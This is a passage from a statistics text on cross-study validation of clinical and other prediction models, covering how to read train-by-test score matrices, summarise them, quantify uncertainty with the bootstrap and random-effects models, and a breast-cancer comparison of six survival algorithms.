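Another possible reason is unreliable labels. In *RobustSleepNet*, Guillot and Thorey (2021) measured this effect with a neural network that assigns each 30 seconds of a night's sleep recording to one of five sleep stages. Five experts had labelled the same 55 nights of patients with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops. The researchers trained the network on one expert's labels at a time and tested it on seven other data sets. The average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and runs here from 0 to 100, was 65.3 with labels from the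 expert who agreed most with the others and 58.7 with labels from the one who agreed least. The recordings were identical, so the labels alone account for the 6.6-point difference.

A weak row may also be due to the algorithm. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compares programs that detect machine-written Chinese text, and in one of its matrices each training set contains text from a different language model. GPT's texts made the best training set for one detector and the worst for another. A matrix for one algorithm can't show whether a weak row is due to the study or to how that algorithm uses it. In the invented example, D's row is weak for both algorithms, so the algorithm is less likely to be the cause.

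A weak column means that models trained on other studies do badly on that study's patients. These patients may be hard for any model to predict, or the study may differ from the rest. The diagonal entry, which is the study's own cross-validated score, can help distinguish the two. If it is low, the patients are probably hard to predict. If it is high, as D's is, the study more likely differs from the others, although a batch effect could have inflated the score.

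Columns also differ for harmless reasons. In the ovarian-cancer data, Trippa and colleagues found two studies in which a C-index above 0.6 was easier to reach than elsewhere, which they attributed to the distribution of the predictors among those patients. Poor labels can also make a study look hard to predict. Guillot and Thorey tested one version of their network on the 55 apnoea nights after training it on the seven other data sets. It scored 79.7 against the experts' consensus and 68.9 against the labels of the expert who agreed least with the others. With only that expert's labels, the data set's column would have looked much weaker.

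### A study that fails in both directions

D has both a weak row and a weak column, which could have several explanations. The disease may work differently in D's patients, so that the predictors relate differently to the outcome. D's laboratory may have introduced a batch effect that happens to be correlated with the outcome, like the portable X-ray machine in the earlier example. Or D may have recorded a different outcome under the same name. The matrix could be identical whether D is a valuable study of a different kind of patient or a bad study with a batch effect.

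The matrix rules out some simple mistakes. If D had swapped the codes for ill and healthy, models from A, B and C would rank its patients backwards and score around 0.3. They score between 0.51 and 0.55, so D's outcome codes are probably not just reversed.

Trippa and colleagues point out that two studies with poor data will both have weak rows and weak columns, so they will look like members of one group. They may still have quite different problems or come from different populations.

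In real data, it can be hard to say whether a study is an outlier in both its row and its column. Guillot and Thorey trained their network on each of eight sleep data sets and tested it on the other seven. They expressed each score as a percentage of the network's cross-validation score within the test set. They describe the CAP data set as an outlier with low row and column means. Its row mean, 74.3, is the lowest of the eight, but its column mean is 84.9, and three other data sets have lower column means, down to 78.4.

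The column mean is misleading here because it depends on which other studies are in the collection. Those three data sets consist mostly of older people, and networks trained on the younger groups do badly on them. The three are also the best training sets in the collection, and a network trained on any of them scores lowest on CAP (80.6, 88.2 and 88.5). So the researchers' description is reasonable, but the row and column means alone do not support it. Two features of CAP could explain its scores, since 92 of its 108 nights come from people with sleep disorders and a single centre scored all 108.

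### Blocks of studies

Sometimes the studies fall into groups, with high scores inside each group and low scores between groups. If the researcher lists similar studies next to each other, the high scores form square blocks along the diagonal. In the invented example, A, B and C form one block and D stands alone. Blocks often correspond to regions or measurement platforms. If every study in one region also used the same platform, the researcher can't tell from the matrix which of the two matters.

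Networks trained on one of the sleep study's three data sets of older people (MrOS, MESA and SHHS) score between 92 and 96 on the other two, in the five pairs that are legible in the published table. Networks trained on the four data sets of mostly younger people (DOD-O, DOD-H, MASS and Sleep-EDF) score only 65 to 84 on the older groups, while networks trained on one of the older groups score 92 to 101 on the younger ones. Age and illness are plausible reasons, since the older groups have a greater variety of disorders, and a network trained on disturbed sleep may also handle normal sleep.

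But networks trained on the three large data sets may do better because those sets are larger and cleaner, rather than because of the people recorded in them. Guillot and Thorey used 250 nights from each large data set, while the four smaller ones have between 25 and 197 nights. They also picked those 250 nights for their high scores in within-study validation, to remove poorly recorded or poorly labelled nights.

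Shared data can also create a block, as the copied photographs did among the grape-leaf collections. A researcher who rearranges the rows and columns until the blocks look as good as possible will find blocks even in noise. Trippa and colleagues warn that scores inside such groups are too optimistic, because the researcher chose the groups for their high scores. Statistical clustering can account for uncertainty about the grouping.

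### When the two directions differ

The score from i to j usually differs from the score from j to i. Guillot and Thorey cite an earlier experiment that used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond what chance would produce. A model trained on healthy sleepers fell from 84.6 to 45.7 when tested on people with apnoea, while a model trained on people with apnoea fell only from 82.3 to 77.6 on healthy sleepers.

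Swapping two studies changes both the training set and the test set, so a difference between the two directions need not mean anything special about the pair. A simple way to separate these effects is to write each score as

z(i, j) = m + r(i) + c(j) + e(i, j)

where m is the overall level, r(i) is how much better or worse than average study i is for training, c(j) is how much easier or harder than average study j is for testing, and e(i, j) is what remains. The difference between the two directions is then

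z(i, j) − z(j, i) = [r(i) − r(j)] + [c(j) − c(i)] + [e(i, j) − e(j, i)].

For example, the sleep network scores 93.0 when it trains on MrOS (men with an average age of 81) and is tested on DOD-H (25 nights from healthy people), but 64.6 in the opposite direction, a difference of 28.4 points. MrOS has a row mean 9.7 points higher than DOD-H, and DOD-H has a column mean 18.1 points higher than MrOS, which adds up to 27.8. Because the matrix has eight studies and an empty diagonal, this sum overstates the combined effect of the training and test sets by a factor of 8/7, and the correct figure is about 24. Most of the difference therefore comes from MrOS being a better training set and DOD-H an easier test set in general, and only about four points are specific to this pair.

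Clear separation between classes can make a study easy to test on but poor to train on. Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, measured how clearly a fixed neural network separates pneumonia images from normal ones in each of five chest X-ray collections. They then trained and tested models on all 20 ordered pairs. Models got higher AUCs when tested on collections with clearer separation (a correlation of 0.93) but lower AUCs when trained on them (a correlation of −0.92). In all ten pairs of collections, training on the one with less clear separation and testing on the other gave the higher AUC. Possibly, models learn little about borderline cases from clear-cut ones.

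These correlations are based on only five collections, and the models had already adapted to unlabelled images from the test collection, which strict cross-study validation doesn't allow. Both correlations kept the same sign without that step, however. This explanation would fit D's high diagonal score and weak row, but not its weak column, because models from the other hospitals should then score well on D's patients.

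### When a model does better away from home

If an off-diagonal score z(i, j) is higher than z(i, i), the model does better on the new study than on its own, which may only mean that the new patients are easier to predict. If z(i, j) is higher than z(j, j), the model does better on study j than a model trained on study j itself. This happened in the sleep data, where the network trained on DOD-O reached 103.4% of DOD-H's own cross-validated score. DOD-H has only 25 nights, so in five-fold cross-validation each of its own networks had 20 nights to train on.

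An imported model can also win because something is wrong with the local test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, adapted language models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and tested each adapted model on nine data sets. On one of these, Semi-Heter, a collection of book records, models trained on the other data sets averaged 141% of the score of models trained on Semi-Heter itself. (This was for models that read both records together and output a classification.)

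The cause was the way Semi-Heter divides its records into training and test parts. In the test part, 82% of the matching pairs had combinations of fields, such as title, publisher and ISBN, that never occurred in the training or validation parts. After Zhang and colleagues redivided the data so that this share fell to 17%, the local models found 96% to 97% of the matching pairs, up from about half or fewer. The 141% therefore reflects the original split more than the quality of the other data sets.

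A model's ranking score can also stay nearly the same on new data while its predicted probabilities get worse. *Bi-Centric Independent Validation of Outcome Prediction after Radioembolization* describes two models, each trained at a different hospital, that predict survival after a radiation treatment for liver cancer. The C-index, a ranking score, barely changed when each model was tested at the other hospital, going from 0.66 to 0.67 for the first model and from 0.68 to 0.66 for the second. But the integrated Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted survival probabilities and is better when lower, rose from 0.08 to 0.12 for the first model and from 0.05 to 0.20 for the second.

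### Means, medians and quantiles

Reducing the matrix to one number for each algorithm is often useful. The candidate summaries below are calculated from the twelve cross-study scores in the invented example.

| Summary | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.611 | 0.630 |
| Median | 0.615 | 0.630 |
| Lower quartile | 0.525 | 0.535 |
| Upper quartile | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.52 |

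The mean uses every score, so an outlier study pulls it down. The median is less sensitive to a few outlying scores, but one outlier study affects a whole row and a whole column. With S studies, that is 2/S of the off-diagonal entries, or half of them when S is 4. Algorithm 1 has six scores between 0.50 and 0.55 and six between 0.68 and 0.72, so its median, 0.615, is not near any of its scores. If the score from A to C were 0.54 instead of 0.68, the median would drop to 0.545, while the mean would drop only to 0.599.

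The median works better in larger collections. With eight studies and one outlier, only a quarter of the entries are affected. With two outliers, as in the breast-cancer data described later, 26 of 56 entries (46%) are affected, which is close to the point where the median fails. The upper quartile resists more outliers, but it describes the favourable pairs and so gives little information about risk. The lower quartile or the minimum is more useful to a hospital concerned about the worst case.

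Comparing the mean with the median can also show how the scores are spread. In the record-matching experiment, models that read both records together kept a mean of 79.1% and a median of 83.0% of the local score, so a minority of bad pairs lowered the mean. Models that process each record separately kept a mean of 36.9% and a median of 28.8%. Most of their pairs were bad, and a few good ones raised the mean.

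Percentages like these depend on what the researcher divides by. Partin and colleagues divide each score by the training study's diagonal score, which shows how much performance a model loses when tested on another study. Guillot and Thorey, like Zhang and colleagues, divide by the test study's diagonal score, which shows how close the model comes to one trained on the test study's own data. The second ratio is more useful to a hospital choosing between an outside model and one trained on its own data.

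Both ratios can mislead. In the first matrix, D's row mean of 0.523 is 62% of its diagonal score, but guessing would score 0.5. After subtracting 0.5 from both numbers, the row mean is only 7% of the diagonal score. A weak algorithm can also look robust because its within-study score is low to begin with. In the drug-response benchmark, a neural network called tCNNS had relatively high scaled scores, but its average R² within screens was 0.632, against 0.785 for the best model.

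### When to drop a study

Removing D from the invented example halves the gap, but Algorithm 2 has the higher cross-study mean both with D (0.630 against 0.611) and without it (0.725 against 0.697). Whether to include D therefore matters little for picking an algorithm, though it matters a lot for predicting how well the algorithm's models will work at the next hospital.

Dropping a study is defensible if the reason would hold even if its scores had been high. For example, D's records may show that its staff mixed up samples, that it measured a different outcome, or that its patients belong to a group the model is not meant for. It doesn't matter if the low scores prompted the researcher to look, but the researcher should then check A, B and C for the same fault, because a study with good scores can have it too.

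Dropping D only because its scores are low hides evidence that the models may do worse at some hospitals. D may be an ordinary hospital whose patients or equipment differ from the others', and the next hospital may resemble it. Models from A, B and C average 0.697 on one another's data and 0.527 on D's. If one in four future hospitals resembles D, these models would average about 0.65 at future hospitals, but leaving D out would give an estimate of 0.70.

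A study's row and column can also be left out separately. A developer who decides not to train on D can leave out its row, which gives a mean of 0.64 over the nine remaining cross-study scores. Leaving out D's column is a much stronger step, because it assumes that nobody will use the model at a hospital like D.

If no independent reason turns up, it is better to report the results both with and without the study. Trippa and colleagues did something similar for four lung-cancer studies. Models trained on the largest study predicted survival much better in one of the other three than in the remaining two. In those two, the models failed, and training on more patients made the scores worse. The researchers concluded that the average over all three described the results incompletely and that the report should include the discrepancy.

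## Uncertainty and groups of similar studies

A low score between two studies may mean that the studies really differ, or only that one happened to enrol unusual patients. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know how much the scores in the matrix would vary by chance.

### Two sources of chance

The scores depend partly on which patients happened to enroll. If hospital A had enrolled different people from the same population, its model would be slightly different, and so would every score in A's row and column. If a model's true AUC at a hospital is 0.70 and the test set has 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.05, so an observed AUC of 0.62 or 0.78 would not be surprising. With 500 patients of each kind, the standard error is about 0.016.

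The other source of uncertainty is which studies happen to exist. Eight groups published data on a question, and another eight might have had different equipment and patients. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, build the same kind of train-by-test matrix for predictions of how people value gambles, and separate the two sources. Adding observations to each study produces better models and so changes the scores, while adding studies leaves the typical scores where they are but gives a better estimate of how widely they range. A matrix of eight large studies therefore still contains only eight examples of what a study can be like. *Model validation in machine learning* applies the same rule to brain recordings, where 600 recordings from 30 people count as 30 units if the model is meant for new people.

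### Scores that share a study

The 56 cross-study scores from eight studies amount to far fewer than 56 independent pieces of evidence. The seven scores in a row all come from one model, so a poor model lowers all of them. The seven scores in a column all use the same test patients. At most four of the 56 scores can be chosen so that no two share a study.

The formula from the previous section, z(i, j) = m + r(i) + c(j) + e(i, j), shows how much this matters. Suppose the training effects r vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.03, the test effects c with 0.04, and the remainders e with 0.02, all independently. The variance of the average score is then

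(0.03² + 0.04²) / S + 0.02² / (S(S − 1)).

With S = 8, the standard error of the average is 0.018. Treating the 56 scores as independent gives 0.007, which makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The average of the 56 scores is about as precise as an average of nine independent scores.

Researchers often make the equivalent mistake within a single study. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their patients, so the scores from the ten folds are correlated. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 articles from high-impact journals that had used a statistical test on fold scores to compare predictions. In 204 of them (97%), the test assumed that the folds were independent. To measure the effect, the team repeatedly compared two models designed to have the same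 expected accuracy. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in at most 5% of such comparisons. The two most popular tests found one in about 19% after a single round of ten-fold cross-validation, and in 77% after 30 rounds.

The fold scores alone aren't enough to correct for this. Their sample variance equals, on average, the true variance multiplied by (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between folds, and we can't work out both quantities from one number. Zeng and colleagues repeatedly split the patients at random into two halves and cross-validate separately in each half. The halves share no patients, so their results are independent, and the researcher can estimate the variance and the correlation separately. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) estimates the correlation by resampling instead. In its simulations, intervals that ignored the correlation contained the true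 value too rarely. Comparisons of two algorithms can be especially unreliable. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) identifies a case where a common method for putting a confidence interval on the difference fails, and cautions against reading much into small differences.

In the leave-one-in design, different training sets have no patients in common if the researcher has removed duplicates. But scores in the same row or column are still dependent, so a t-test on the 56 paired differences between two algorithms would also produce too many false positives.

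### Resampling patients and rebuilding the matrix

Trippa and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure the chance variation due to patients, including for a whole matrix. The bootstrap imitates a new sample by drawing from the old one with replacement.

```
repeat B times:
    for each study s:
        draw n_s patients from the n_s patients in s, with replacement
    for each study s:
        train a model on the patients drawn from s
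        for each study v other than s:
            Z*(s, v) = score of that model on the patients drawn from v
```

Each repetition gives a complete new matrix. The standard deviation of an entry's B values estimates its standard error, and how two entries vary together across repetitions estimates their covariance. Six studies give 30 entries, with 30 variances and 435 covariances. To compare two algorithms, a researcher can train both on the same drawn patients and measure the spread of the difference between their results.

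The models must be retrained every time. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that in ordinary cross-validation each patient affects the result in two ways, by being tested and by helping to train the models that test others. Formulas that treat the model as fixed, such as DeLong's method for the AUC, include only the uncertainty from the test patients. The paper also shows that, to a first approximation, the variance of K-fold cross-validation does not depend on the number of folds, so using twenty folds instead of five will do little to make the diagonal of the matrix more precise.

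Retraining on every bootstrap sample takes a lot of computation. Trippa and colleagues resampled their matrices 1,000 times, which for six studies means training at least 6,000 models per algorithm. A bootstrap sample also contains some patients more than once. If copies of one patient fall into different folds when the researcher chooses the algorithm's settings, the choice will favour settings that overfit to individual patients, so all copies of a patient should go into the same fold.

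The bootstrap describes what would happen if the same groups repeated the same studies with new patients from the same populations. A researcher can instead imitate a new set of studies by drawing whole studies with replacement. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) does this with 76 American test hospitals, but cautions that six units are too few for strong conclusions about hospitals in general. If a study is drawn twice in a cross-study matrix, one copy must not be used to test a model trained on the other.

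### A model that lets studies share a group

Trippa and colleagues use the bootstrap results in a statistical model that sorts studies into groups. For a training study s and a test study v, the model is

Z(s, v) = μ(C(s), C(v)) + ε(s, v).

C(s) is the group that contains study s, and μ(C(s), C(v)) is the expected score when training on any study from the first group and testing on any study from the second. The errors ε are normally distributed, with the covariances from the bootstrap. Two studies in the same group have the same expected scores with every other study, whether they are used for training or testing.

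In the previous section's invented matrix, A, B and C could form one group and D another. For algorithm 1, the expected score would be about 0.70 within the first group, 0.53 from the first group to D, and 0.52 from D to the first group. These are plain averages, whereas the full model would weight the scores by their errors. We can't estimate the expected score between two studies like D from this matrix, because it includes only one.

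The groups and their number are unknown, so the model needs a prior, which gives the probability of each possible grouping before anyone sees the scores. Trippa and colleagues use a Dirichlet process, which can be described as if the studies arrived one at a time. The first study starts a group. Each later study joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of studies already in it, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant a. If a = 1 and A, B and C are already in one group, D joins them with probability 3/4 and starts its own group with probability 1/4.

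The scores then change these probabilities. If each score has a standard error of 0.03, D's scores are more than five standard errors below the rest, and the model will almost certainly separate it. If the standard error is 0.10, a single group remains plausible, especially since all of D's scores depend on the same patients, and one unlucky sample could have lowered them together. The bootstrap covariances account for this dependence. The final estimates average over all possible groupings, weighted by their probabilities, which pulls extreme scores towards the overall mean.

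Trippa and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. Nine studies of 300 patients formed three groups that differed in how accurately they had measured the predictors. Over 500 simulations, an average of 1.63 studies had to be moved to another group to turn the estimated grouping into the true one. The model's estimates of the expected scores were closer to the truth than the raw scores for every pair of studies. But the simulated studies fell into groups, as the model assumes. If real studies differ gradually, the model may give misleadingly narrow intervals, because it assumes that all the studies in a group have exactly the same expected scores.

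### The ovarian-cancer application

In their main application, to the nine ovarian-cancer studies described earlier, Trippa and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose genes in advance on biological grounds. They trained one ridge regression for survival on all the available genes, and another only on genes from a published list of 151 involved in repairing the DNA damage caused by platinum chemotherapy. They used equal-sized training samples, which limited the main analysis to the six largest studies.

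Every estimated C-index was between 0.5 and 0.6, so both versions ranked patients only slightly better than chance. With all genes, there was a 78% probability that every expected score exceeded 0.5, which leaves a 22% chance that the models were no better than guessing for at least one combination of groups.

Using all genes gave better estimates than using the preselected repair list for every pair of studies. For each pair, the probability that the list was worse was above 0.67. A probability of 0.67 is odds of only about two to one, and the pairs share studies, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. The result suggests, but not strongly, that genes outside the list carry some information about survival. Two methods more flexible than ridge regression did no better than it did. A kernel method was clearly worse, and random survival forests, which average many decision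 trees, had lower estimates for at least 66% of the expected scores under every setting tried.

For both gene sets, the most representative grouping put Bonome and colleagues (2008) and Tothill and colleagues (2008) in one group and the other four studies in another. However, the probability that all six studies belonged together was above 0.15, and it was above 0.12 when the three small studies were included. Trippa and colleagues call this moderate evidence for separate groups. How much of this evidence comes from the data depends on the prior. With a = 1, for example, the prior probability that six studies form one group is 1/6, or about 0.17.

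They also investigated what separated the groups. If one group had poor data, models trained only within a test study's own group should have done noticeably better or worse than models trained on patients from all nine studies, but there was little difference. They then grouped the studies by how gene activity relates to survival and got a very different result. Both results fit their explanation that patients in the Bonome and Tothill studies are easier to rank. The microarrays are a less likely cause, because both studies used chips from Affymetrix's U133 family, but so did the largest study, which ended up in the other group.

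The evidence for groups was stronger in the four lung-cancer studies. Prediction models trained on the largest study had performed well on one of the others. The grouping model put those two studies in one group and the remaining two in another. This exact grouping had a probability of 0.44, and the groupings that differ from it by moving one study had a combined probability of 0.48. The largest study had combined data from four institutions, and the grouping model gave a probability of 0.83 that those four belonged together, so differences between institutions alone do not seem to have produced the split.

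### Should an algorithm work across groups?

Trippa and colleagues would compare algorithms within groups of similar studies, without requiring them to transfer between groups that truly differ.

A future hospital may belong to none of the groups. The model allows for this because the rule that forms the groups also applies to the next study. With a = 1 and ovarian groups of four and two, the next study would join the larger group with probability 4/7, the smaller with probability 2/7, and start a new group with probability 1/7. The existing scores give almost no information about what to expect in a new group.

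Even a hospital that belongs to an existing group may not know which one. It can look up the relevant scores if the groups correspond to regions or instruments, but if they correspond to something that appears only in the outcomes, it has to collect outcomes first. Within-group averages are therefore useful for comparing algorithms, but they predict performance poorly at a new site unless the cause of the grouping is known.

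### Predicting the score in a new study

A forecast for a new site should include the average score and two intervals. The confidence interval shows how precisely the researcher has estimated the average over all possible studies. The prediction interval shows where a single new study's score is likely to fall.

Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, calculate both with a random-effects model. It assumes that each of k studies has its own true score, that these true scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that each observed score adds sampling error. The 95% intervals are

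confidence interval: μ̂ ± t(k − 1) · q · σ̂

prediction interval: μ̂ ± t(k − 2) · √(τ̂² + σ̂²)

where σ̂ is the standard error of the average, q is a correction for small numbers of studies, and t is the 97.5% point of Student's t-distribution with the degrees of freedom in brackets.

They recommend doing the calculation on the logit scale, log(AUC / (1 − AUC)). An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a good model can do much worse than its average in some studies but only slightly better in others, which skews the scores. For QRISK2, a British model of heart-disease risk tested in 25 general practices, the prediction interval was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale.

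Suppose a model trained on one study has AUCs of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80 at six other hospitals. On the logit scale these are 0.49, 0.66, 0.85, 0.94, 1.15 and 1.39, with a mean of 0.914 and a variance of 0.106. If each has a standard error of 0.20 on that scale, or about 0.04 in AUC, sampling error accounts for 0.20² = 0.040 of the variance, which leaves τ̂² = 0.066 for real differences between hospitals. The standard error of the average is √(0.106 / 6) = 0.133, and q is 1 because the standard errors are equal. The confidence interval is 0.914 ± 2.571 × 0.133, and the prediction interval is 0.914 ± 2.776 × √(0.066 + 0.018). The table shows these results as AUCs, along with the results for 24 hospitals that varied by the same amount.

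| | 6 hospitals | 24 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.53 to 0.85 | 0.59 to 0.81 |

As more hospitals are added, the confidence interval keeps shrinking, but the prediction interval does not shrink below the real variation between hospitals. The prediction interval is for the true AUC at the next hospital. The AUC observed in that hospital's sample would vary even more.

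*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model that predicts which dialysis patients have errors in their medication records. Its AUC, after a bootstrap correction within the pooled data, was 0.701. When the researchers held out each of the four centres in turn, the AUCs were 0.628, 0.789, 0.462 and 0.773. If these are treated as four independent draws, the range for the score observed at a fifth centre is about 0.15 to 0.96, which is too wide to be informative. With so few centres, it is better to report every score than to rely on a summary.

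A single published 95% prediction interval may be much too wide or much too narrow. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. With seven studies that varied considerably, intervals from the usual formulas covered on average only 80% to 90% of the distribution of true effects. A more elaborate bootstrap method averaged about 94%, but individual intervals were rarely close to that. With five studies, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of the distribution, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. The simulations used differences between treatment groups instead of AUCs, but Mátrai and colleagues expect the conclusions to hold for other measures.

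The random-effects formulas suit one fixed model tested at several hospitals. The whole matrix is more relevant for forecasting how an algorithm will do when both the training study and the test study are new, but its entries are not independent. Andrews and colleagues have a method for this that does not assume a normal distribution. Suppose there are eight studies and a ninth will be added. The highest cross-study score among all nine involves two studies. If the ninth study is no different in kind from the rest, it has a 2/9 chance of being one of those two, and the same chance of being involved in the lowest score. A new score involving the ninth study therefore has at most a 4/9 chance of falling outside the range of the existing 56 scores, so that range is an interval with at least 5/9 (about 56%) coverage.

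More generally, if the interval runs from the (1 − τ) quantile to the τ quantile of the scores, its coverage with n studies is at least 2τ(n − 1)/(n + 1) − 1. Even the full range of scores needs 79 studies to guarantee 95% coverage. The random-effects formula produces a 95% interval from six studies only because it assumes a normal distribution.

Andrews and colleagues applied their method to 44 groups of experimental subjects, using models that predict the guaranteed amount of money a person values as much as a gamble. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods could achieve when fitted to the target group. The 81% interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model with few parameters, and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest. Within most groups, the random forest and the other flexible method were slightly more accurate than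 the economic models, so they behaved like specialist algorithms.

### Do the available studies resemble future ones?

All these forecasts assume that the existing studies and the next one come from a common population of studies. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) states this assumption as two conditions. The groups, here studies, must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a group's size must be unrelated to its distribution. Both conditions can easily fail in medicine. Public data come mostly from research hospitals, and large studies may have simpler entry criteria than small ones. Andrews and colleagues mention energy-saving experiments in which the sites that took part first had characteristics correlated with the size of the effect.

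The assumption also depends on what counts as a study. Of the 44 subject groups, 30 came from one paper. Treating each group as a unit gives a forecast for another group, possibly from the same paper, while treating each paper as a unit gives a forecast for a new paper but leaves only 14 examples. Andrews and colleagues did the analysis both ways and got similar results. Running both analyses is also a useful check when hospitals belong to the same network or trial.

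A researcher can also calculate the effect of a violation. If each kind of study is at most Γ times more or less common among future sites than among existing ones, the guarantee becomes 2τ(n − 1)/(n + Γ²) − 1. With 44 studies, τ = 0.95 and Γ = 2, the guarantee falls from 81% to 70%. The interval also gets wider, because the researcher has to give more weight to the least favourable studies.

One can partly test the prediction intervals by leaving out each study in turn, calculating an interval from the rest, and counting how often the omitted study's score falls outside it. Leaving out the most recent studies together is closer to a real forecast, since equipment and treatment change over time. With eight studies, though, the test can reveal only serious failures. If the intervals really covered 85% of studies instead of 95%, all eight scores would still fall inside about 27% of the time,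 even if the eight checks were independent. The test also can't show whether the intervals hold for kinds of hospitals that have never published any data.

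## The breast-cancer experiment that compared the two kinds of validation

In the invented example of hospitals A to D, within-study and cross-study validation ranked two algorithms in opposite order. Bernau and colleagues applied both methods to six algorithms and eight breast-cancer studies to see how much the methods differ in practice. They then repeated the comparison on simulated patients, for whom they could work out which algorithm was really best. Bernau's doctoral thesis, *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data* (2014), describes the same experiment and adds checks on the simulation and full ranking tables.

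### The studies and the algorithms

The task was to predict how long a patient would live before breast cancer spread to distant organs, using gene activity in the tumour. The researchers used only tumours with oestrogen receptors and only measurements from Affymetrix's HG-U133 family of microarrays. Eight public data sets qualified, with 1,555 such patients in total.

| Study | Source | Patients | Treatment after surgery | Months until a quarter had the outcome |
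|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Two centres in California | 75 | Chemotherapy, hormonal | 42 |
| MNZ | Mainz, Germany | 162 | None | 120 |
| MSK | Memorial Sloan-Kettering, US | 57 | "Combination" | 76 |
| ST1 | Several data sets combined | 507 | Hormonal | 114 |
| ST2 | Several data sets combined | 325 | Hormonal | 126 |
| TRB | TransBIG, a European consortium | 134 | None | 143 |
| UNT | Oxford, UK | 86 | None | 151 |
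| VDX | Veridex, the Netherlands | 209 | None | 44 |

Only MNZ came from a population-based group of patients, and only four studies gave their recruitment dates. A quarter of the patients in UNT had the outcome by 151 months, compared with 44 months in VDX, although neither group had treatment after surgery. Bernau describes such differences as hard to explain. ST1 and ST2 both include data from a source labelled TAM, so training on one and testing on the other may be an easier test than using two unrelated studies.

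All six algorithms compute a risk score as a weighted sum of gene activities, but they choose the weights differently. Ridge regression and the lasso fit a Cox model, in which each gene multiplies the hazard (the rate at which patients have the outcome) by a constant factor. Ridge gives every gene a small weight, while the lasso sets most weights to zero. CoxBoost builds a Cox model in many small steps. Unicox starts from a separate Cox model for each gene. SuperPC (supervised principal components) picks genes associated with survival and combines them into a few summary variables. Plusminus, the simplest, gives the genes weights of equal size and decides only whether each is positive or negative.

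The researchers built a leave-one-in matrix of C-index scores for each algorithm, with four-fold cross-validation scores on the diagonal. Bernau cautions that computing time limited the search for good settings, so any of the algorithms might do better with more careful tuning.

### Two outlier studies

Ridge regression models trained on CAL or MSK had a C-index of about 0.5 on the other studies, and models trained on the other studies scored about 0.5 on CAL and MSK. Within-study validation is a poor way to find studies like these. For example, SuperPC and Unicox had fairly good within-study scores on MSK.

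The cause is unclear. CAL and MSK have the fewest patients, and Bernau and colleagues also mention larger tumours and more patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Small size could explain the weak rows but not the weak columns, since a small test set makes a score less certain without pulling it towards 0.5. The researchers saw no obvious effect of treatment on cross-study accuracy, but CAL and MSK are the only studies in the table whose patients had treatment other than hormonal treatment alone, so treatment remains a possible cause. Bernau and colleagues left formal methods for finding groups of studies, such as the grouping model of Trippa and colleagues, to later work.

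### The size of the gap

Without CAL and MSK, within-study scores were still about 0.06 higher than cross-study scores. The researchers give an example to show that this difference is large. Suppose half of the patients are at high risk, half are at low risk, and a model always classifies them correctly. If the high-risk group has 2.7 times the hazard of the low-risk group, the model's C-index is 0.62 on average. Raising the C-index to 0.68 requires doubling the hazard ratio to 5.4.

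A short calculation gives nearly the same figures. In half of all pairs, both patients belong to the same group, so the model ties, and a tie counts half. In the other half, the high-risk patient has the outcome first with probability H / (1 + H), where H is the hazard ratio. The C-index is therefore

C = 1/4 + (1/2) × H / (1 + H),

which is 0.615 for H = 2.7 and 0.672 for H = 5.4. Even an enormous hazard ratio would give only 0.75, because the model cannot rank patients within a group. *Equitable Discrimination in Survival Prediction* makes the general point that survival models often score much closer to 0.5 than to 1. This 2025 paper gives a formula for the highest C-index that one can expect from a proportional hazards model, the type to which the Cox model belongs. When the ceiling is that low, a loss of 0.06 is a large part of what a model can achieve.

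Within-study scores were also poor predictors of which studies would do well in cross-study validation. For ridge regression on the six remaining studies, the correlation between a study's within-study score and the average score of its model on the other studies was about 0.2. The correlation between its within-study score and the average score of other studies' models on its patients was −0.33. Bernau suggests that some studies contain study-specific signals, which help prediction within the study and hinder it elsewhere. With only six studies, however, a correlation must be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so neither correlation is strong evidence. For the other algorithms, the first correlation was usually around 0.5 and the second was mostly negative.

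### Did the two methods rank the algorithms differently?

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is based on whether two rankings put each pair of algorithms in the same order. Six algorithms form 15 pairs, and the correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by 15. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If three of the 15 pairs are in opposite order, the correlation is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

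With all eight studies, how closely the two methods' rankings agree depends on how one summarises the matrix. With the mean, both methods put SuperPC first and Unicox second, and the Kendall correlation between the full rankings is 0.6. Bernau attributes SuperPC's first place mainly to the outlier studies, whose scores vary widely around 0.5. With the median, which the researchers recommend, both methods give the same ranking: ridge, Plusminus, SuperPC, Unicox, CoxBoost, lasso. With the upper quartile, the correlation is only 0.07.

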